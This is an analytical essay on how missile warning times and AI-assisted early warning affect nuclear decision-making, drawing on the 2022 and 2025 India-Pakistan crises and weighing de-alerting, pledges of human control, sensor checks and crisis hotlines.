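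According to South Asian Voices, India credited some of this success to Akashteer, a network it describes as fully autonomous and AI-powered. There is good evidence for the interceptions, but not for AI's share in them. The Indian army had also bought new anti-drone weapons and studied the wars in Ukraine and Armenia. An effective defence can give leaders time, because an attack that does no damage puts less pressure on them to respond. South Asian Voices raises concern about the opposite effect, because such networks also pass radar data to the units that carry out strikes.

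The same article says that AI targeting directed strikes on major cities, but it doesn't identify the system or any specific strike. Afzal's claim that rapid detection sped up the alert cycle in one phase of the conflict has a similar weakness. Neither claim shows that software changed how long a leader had to decide.

False information spread widely during the May 2025 conflict. The most dangerous rumour was that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha base. It spread through unclear footage and false reports of radiation leaks, and at least one of the videos came from another conflict. India's air force denied the strike. A government that believed such a story about its own weapons might have felt pressure to use the rest. Pakistan could check its own site, but an outside government trying to judge Pakistan's next move could not.

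Akhtar writes that fabricated content and AI-aided disinformation made events harder to verify, and that deepfakes may leave leaders less time to decide. But people can put a new caption on an old video without AI, and official spokesmen made some of the least plausible claims. No public evidence shows that a fabricated image changed a military decision in those four days.

### What the two militaries are building

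India has since sped up its plans for military AI. South Asian Voices reports that it wants 52 AI-based satellites within five years, and that its army has a roadmap for using AI to process battlefield information. A planned stealth fighter would use AI to detect threats and manage its sensors. In June 2025, Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, a senior Indian officer, said that whoever could observe, decide and act "the fastest" would win future wars.

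Pakistan's air force has had an AI centre, CENTAIC, since 2020. It works on threat recognition, data fusion and electronic warfare. Indian politicians have suggested that it ties Pakistan's forces to China's, but South Asian Voices finds no sign of shared operational systems or live data links. Pakistan says China has offered it KJ-500 radar aircraft. These could detect low-flying missiles well before a ground radar does, which might lengthen Pakistan's decision time more than faster software would.

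Pakistan's new Army Rocket Force Command could also reduce confusion. It will handle only conventional missiles, and Akhtar expects it to separate them more clearly from nuclear ones. But it will also give Pakistan more ways to strike quickly without nuclear weapons, so a future exchange could be faster.

### Why neither event went nuclear

Missiles left far less time in 2022 and 2025 than leaders had at Kargil or Balakot, yet neither event led to nuclear use. One explanation is that both countries saw little incentive to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control escalation. McClafferty (2026) draws this conclusion in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* from interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers. The same confidence also encouraged both countries to take bigger risks with conventional weapons. However, the interviews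 took place after the conflict had ended safely, and the Indian and Pakistani interviewees disagreed about how weak the incentives had been.

Akhtar credits deterrence and Pakistan's ability to hit back without nuclear weapons. Clary stresses that both governments chose their steps carefully, even when the other side misread them. By the morning of 10 May, each government could also tell its public that it had won.

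American mediation is another possible explanation. Rubio and Vance made phone calls before and after the worst night, and Clary judges that American pressure helped to end the fighting. India insists that the two militaries ended it between themselves. Mediation can't explain March 2022, when nobody had time to mediate. Luck explains more of that case, because the missile hit nobody and came during a ceasefire. It is a weaker explanation for May 2025, when dozens of missiles and hundreds of drones crossed the border over four days.

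The best explanation for both events is that nobody had to make a nuclear decision before the missiles landed. Pakistani officers may have had 30 seconds to guess what was heading for Nur Khan, but their government did not need to fire a nuclear weapon in that time. That could change. The Federation of American Scientists quotes research in which former Indian officials suggested that part of India's nuclear force can now be ready to fire "within seconds or minutes". If Pakistan responded by keeping its own warheads on their launchers, a stray missile or a strike like the one on Nur Khan could force its leaders to decide before impact whether to fire them.

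## Measures to lengthen the time to decide

Pakistan's government had no nuclear decision to make while the Indian missile was in the air in 2022, partly because it kept its warheads in storage. Storing warheads can give leaders far more time than faster software can, but it also delays retaliation if an attack is real. Other proposals leave the weapons' readiness unchanged and are meant to improve decisions in the minutes after a warning, through promises to keep humans in control, better checks on the warning, or quicker contact with the other government.

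Governments are in a poor position to negotiate measures that lengthen decision time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and in May the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, casts doubt on whether Cold War arms control can work for three major nuclear powers. Measures that one government can take alone therefore have a better chance of being adopted.

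### Changing the forces

Ending launch on warning would remove the president's deadline. A president who had ruled out launching before impact would have hours or days to decide, instead of about ten minutes. Blair campaigned for this, and the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) asks states to move away from launch on warning and "extend decision time". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* gives the main objection, that absorbing a real attack would be catastrophic. But launching early would not stop the warheads already in flight. By waiting, the United States would give up the 400 missiles in its silos, and an enemy that expected to destroy them might find a first strike slightly more attractive.

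A rival could not verify such a policy, because the missiles would still be able to launch at short notice. The president would gain the time whether or not the rival believed the policy was real. Even so, governments are moving in the other direction. Su and colleagues find that states with a launch-on-warning posture seem to hold to it more firmly than before. The United States suspects China of moving towards such a posture, and Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's missile force, has said that China could respond "within a few minutes". India has reportedly been negotiating to buy a long-range warning radar from Russia.

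A government can also make a quick launch physically impossible. Each American missile silo has a safety switch that maintenance crews turn to block launch commands while they work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing Nuclear Missiles* proposes leaving the switches in that position, so that a crew would have to travel to each silo before its missile could fire. Making 450 missiles ready again would take from about half a day to several days, according to different estimates. The president could order the change without anyone else's agreement. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, describe the aim as giving the president as much time as possible to decide. Decision time is a better test than alert status alone, since a president might still feel rushed into putting the missiles back on alert.

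The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that putting them back on alert in a crisis could start a race. Satellites would show crews driving to the silos, the rival would send out its own crews, and the side that started first would for a while have more missiles ready. Suppose each side has 450 missiles and works at a steady pace, but one starts three hours earlier. If the whole job takes half a day, the early starter builds a lead of about 110 missiles. If it takes three days, the lead is about 20. A slower process is therefore safer, provided the other side notices quickly. It would also give both governments hours to talk.

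Even a lead of 110 missiles gives little advantage over a country with submarines at sea, because that country can retaliate at any point in the race. A country that keeps all its weapons in silos or garrisons has more to fear from such a lead and might refuse to take them off alert.

Separating warheads from missiles, as India and Pakistan have usually done in peacetime, also lengthens the time to decide. But leaders may be tempted to bring the warheads out early in a crisis, before an enemy can strike the storage sites. India's new sealed canisters could shorten the time to decide, because they allow a mobile launcher to carry a missile with its warhead already attached.

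An inspector with the right instrument might be able to tell what a canister holds, which a satellite can't do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforcing a treaty on intermediate-range missiles used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. To use this kind of inspection, India and Pakistan would have to allow each other's inspectors close to their launchers, which seems unlikely at present.

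The most thorough change would be to give up silo-based missiles and rely on submarines. In the United States this would require a new law. Every year since the 2017 budget, Congress has barred the air force from deploying fewer than 400 land-based missiles, and the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that the 2026 defence act wrote this minimum into permanent law. The safety switches would probably comply with that law, since the missiles would stay in their silos.

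Relying on submarines also makes sense only while they can stay hidden. Su and colleagues suggest protecting them with rules of conduct for underwater drones and other AI-enabled systems, modelled partly on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

### Promises of human control

Pledges to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons have wider political support than changes to nuclear forces, but they do not give leaders more time to decide. The pledges also differ in what they cover.

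| Date | Who made the pledge | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States | All actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| 2022 | Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and executing their own decisions |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
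| November 2026 | United States and China, reportedly | Military decisions made with AI |

The American, British and French wording on nuclear weapons is the broadest because it includes actions critical to informing a decision, and an early-warning assessment surely helps to inform one. But no government has said which actions count as "critical".

Chris McGuire, who proposed the American pledge in 2021, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea odd and that it got into the 2022 policy review because they had more pressing concerns. Pranay Vaddi counts the matching American and Chinese statements of 2024 as a win but "wouldn't call it an agreement". The 2026 understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi is weaker still. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it is known from a television interview with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,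 and does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control over whole nuclear command systems and warns that AI could lead to "shortened action and response windows". It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

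*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives their reasons. The American, British and French governments, which had all made similar pledges, complained that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan wanted the resolution to also cover AI risks outside nuclear command systems.

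India later told the UN that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It also promotes a long-running resolution in favour of lower alert levels, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Messmer proposes extending the 2024 US–China pledge to all nine states, or having each government make its own statement if a joint one is too difficult.

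Some countries without nuclear weapons dislike the principle that humans should decide whether to use them. Su and colleagues report that officials from these countries feared it might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States dropped a sentence on the subject from its 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking other signatories.

American law adds little so far. The 2025 defence act states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The provision's title in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes it as a "sense of Congress", which normally means a statement of opinion with no penalty. In 2023, members of Congress introduced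 a bill to bar federal spending on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system. Neither measure sets a standard for the evidence presented to the president.

### Two minutes and one assessment

Suppose software has merged the satellite and radar data into a single, high-confidence report of an attack. The STRATCOM commander repeats it to the president, and the advisers on the call have seen nothing else. The president has two minutes left and approves a launch. Both governments could say they had kept the 2024 pledge, because a person made the decision and people carried it out. But the president had nothing to compare the report with and no time to ask for more information.

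One way to measure what the person adds is to compare how often they would approve a launch after a true alarm and after a false one. The percentages below are invented.

| How the president decides | Approves if the alarm is true | Approves if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the report | 95% | 95% |
| Doubts every report equally | 50% | 50% |
| Compares it with independent evidence | 95% | 10% |

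The doubtful president makes fewer mistaken launches than the trusting one, but is no better at telling a true alarm from a false one. Only the president with independent evidence can do that. A president who never launches on warning would avoid mistaken launches without having to judge the alarm, but adopting that rule would be a change in nuclear posture.

To require real judgement, a pledge of human control would have to guarantee decision-makers some evidence that the software had not already processed, enough time to compare it, and an explicit option to wait. Su and colleagues cite experts who call such pledges "little more than an illusion of safety" if they lack benchmarks of this kind.

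Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, worries in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that speed will also weaken people's oversight of the plans behind a decision. Kimball quotes the STRATCOM commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission. A president could approve a plan that software helped to write, in response to a warning that software also helped to produce.

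### Safeguards in the warning system

The simplest safeguard is to require a second, independent sensor to confirm an attack before a warning goes to the president, but waiting for confirmation leaves less time to decide. In Blair's timetable, the radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, and the president must decide by minute 17. If staff waited for the radars before starting the call, they would need another six minutes to assemble the advisers and give the briefing, leaving the president at most one minute.

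A better version of the rule would let staff call the president at minute 4 on satellite data but would prevent anyone from sending a launch order until a radar had confirmed the attack. The president would keep most of the time to think, and a faulty satellite could not cause a launch on its own. An enemy could exploit the rule by jamming or destroying the radars, and the rule might prevent any launch before impact if the missile came from a nearby submarine. A country whose forces would survive an attack could accept these risks because it could still retaliate afterward.

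Depp and Scharre raised the idea of having a second AI model check the first. The second model could do this in seconds, without waiting for a radar. The check could catch a fault in one program, but it would not help if both models received the same false data.

Software can also show how uncertain an assessment is, but a single confidence score, like the one in the Pentagon's 2026 request, can hide a disagreement between sensors. A more useful display would list which sensors have detected the missiles, which should have but have not, and which cannot yet. In 1979 and 1980, officers used this kind of comparison to recognise false alarms. The main objection is that a longer display takes longer to read, and the president's briefing lasts about a minute.

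The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the US Senate in June, would require autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to show their operators in real time whether the data behind their output are good enough. It would also require adequate training, with a review every quarter. These requirements apply to weapon systems, so they would probably not cover missile-warning software.

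Su and colleagues recommend that reviews of nuclear safety, like the one the United States carried out in 2022, examine how AI could fail. They also suggest stricter standards for high-risk uses of AI and a way to shut a system down. Shutting down faulty software during an alarm would leave officers with raw sensor data, so they would have to practise working without the software.

Drills in which the AI fails would provide that practice. If the software makes one mistake in 1,000 reports and an officer handles one report a day, the officer will wait nearly three years on average to see one. Drills can present mistakes much more often. In Tao's experiment, one bad assessment during practice was enough to restore caution. A good programme would also include alarming reports that the AI correctly dismisses, so that officers learn when to believe it.

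The United States already has procedures that could include such drills. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction that sets rules for testing the missile-warning system while it is in operation. A drill could, however, cause the kind of error it is meant to prevent. In November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live screens, so the drills would have to run on separate equipment.

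### Reaching the other government

A hotline gains time only if one side calls and the other answers. India and Pakistan have several hotlines, and in February 2021 their heads of military operations agreed to use theirs to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". But they did not use it during the missile accident a year later, and in May 2025 Pakistan's first call went unanswered.

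The two countries also agreed in 2005 to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. According to the Stimson Center, the agreement leaves out cruise missiles because both governments saw ballistic missiles as the main carriers of nuclear weapons. Pakistan has since fielded nuclear-capable cruise missiles. India maintains that its own are conventional and fears that including them would suggest otherwise. After the 2022 accident, several analysts called for the agreement to cover cruise missiles. India instead dismissed the officers responsible and reviewed its procedures. It has kept contact with Pakistan to a minimum since 2019, and a new agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism.

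Extending the agreement would still be useful, because officers could check an unexpected missile against a list of planned tests. But it would not have warned Pakistan in 2022, because that launch was an accident and could not have been announced in advance. Reporting accidental launches would require a separate channel for missile incidents.

The 2022 flight shows what such a channel might achieve. If India fired the missile near Ambala, it flew for three or four minutes before Pakistani radar detected it, and landed almost seven minutes after that. The launch crew may have known at once that something had gone wrong. A prepared message sent within two minutes of launch would have reached Pakistan before the missile appeared on its radar. The message could have given the number, type and direction of the missiles, with all but a few details written in advance.

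To be fast enough, the message would have to go straight to the air-defence centres, which Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not do. Su and colleagues propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they think could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. There are precedents, such as the link the United States and Russia agreed on in 2013 for cyber incidents. After several scares over large military exercises in the late 1980s and early 1990s, India and Pakistan agreed to announce exercises near the border.

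### What would work in five minutes

A missile can fly between India and Pakistan in five minutes, which leaves no time for any measure that requires discussion. In a war, the enemy also has reason to block or fake messages.

| Measure | Useful in a five-minute flight? | How it could fail in war |
|---|---|---|
| Call between leaders | Hardly ever | Nobody answers, the line is cut, or someone imitates the caller |
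| Prepared accident message | Yes, if it goes out in the first minute or two | Jamming, stolen codes or disbelief |
| Advance notice of tests | Yes, if the radar crews have it | An attacker could use a test as cover |
| Second sensor | Only if it can already detect the missile | Jamming or destruction |
| Second AI model | Yes | The enemy feels out an input that fools both |
| Warheads in storage | Yes, because the weapons can't be fired in that time | The government takes the warheads out early in the crisis |

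A voice is poor proof of identity, as the hoax call to Pakistan's president in 2008 showed, and AI can now copy a particular person's voice. A coded message between two military centres would be much harder to fake.

Even an authentic message could be a lie, since an attacker might describe the first missile of a surprise attack as an accident. The receiving side can limit that risk by believing the message only while it matches what the radars show. For example, it could accept that one missile heading for open country was an accident, but not 20 heading for air bases. A country that believed a false message about a single missile could still lose a command post, so this kind of channel is safest for a country that could retaliate after such a loss.

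### Time, cooperation and verification

The next table compares the main measures. "Verify" means that a rival could confirm the measure was in place.

| Measure | Time gained for the leader | Needs the rival's cooperation? | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending launch on warning | Hours or days | No | No |
| Turning the silo safety switches | However long a crew takes to reach the first silo, and half a day or more for all 450 missiles | No | Partly, with inspections |
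| Storing warheads separately | Probably hours or more | No | Partly, with inspections |
| Relying on submarines | Hours or days | No | Yes, by checking that silos are empty |
| Pledging human control | None | No | No |
| Requiring a second sensor before a launch order | None, but it prevents a launch on one faulty sensor | No | No |
| Running drills in which the AI fails | None, but officers may use their time better | No | Hardly |
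| Giving notice of cruise missile tests | Minutes, for planned tests only | Yes | Yes, when tests take place |
| Opening a missile-incident channel | Minutes | Yes | Yes, through regular trial messages |

The measures that gain the most time can begin with an order or a law in one country. The main obstacle is the fear that a rival would take advantage, and verification could reduce that fear.

Verification is much harder for software than for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors can measure a missile and agree on the result, but no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will behave safely. A government could demonstrate its warning software to a rival and install a different version the next day. It would also be reluctant to reveal how the software recognises an attack, because the rival could use this to fool the software.

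Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI. Much of the technology comes from private companies, so some of the testing standards are already public, and governments could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. Armed forces also take years to absorb new software, which would give an agreement time to have some effect. An agreement could set out how each side tests its warning software, but it could not prove what the software would do in a real attack, so a government would still need weapons that allow it to wait.
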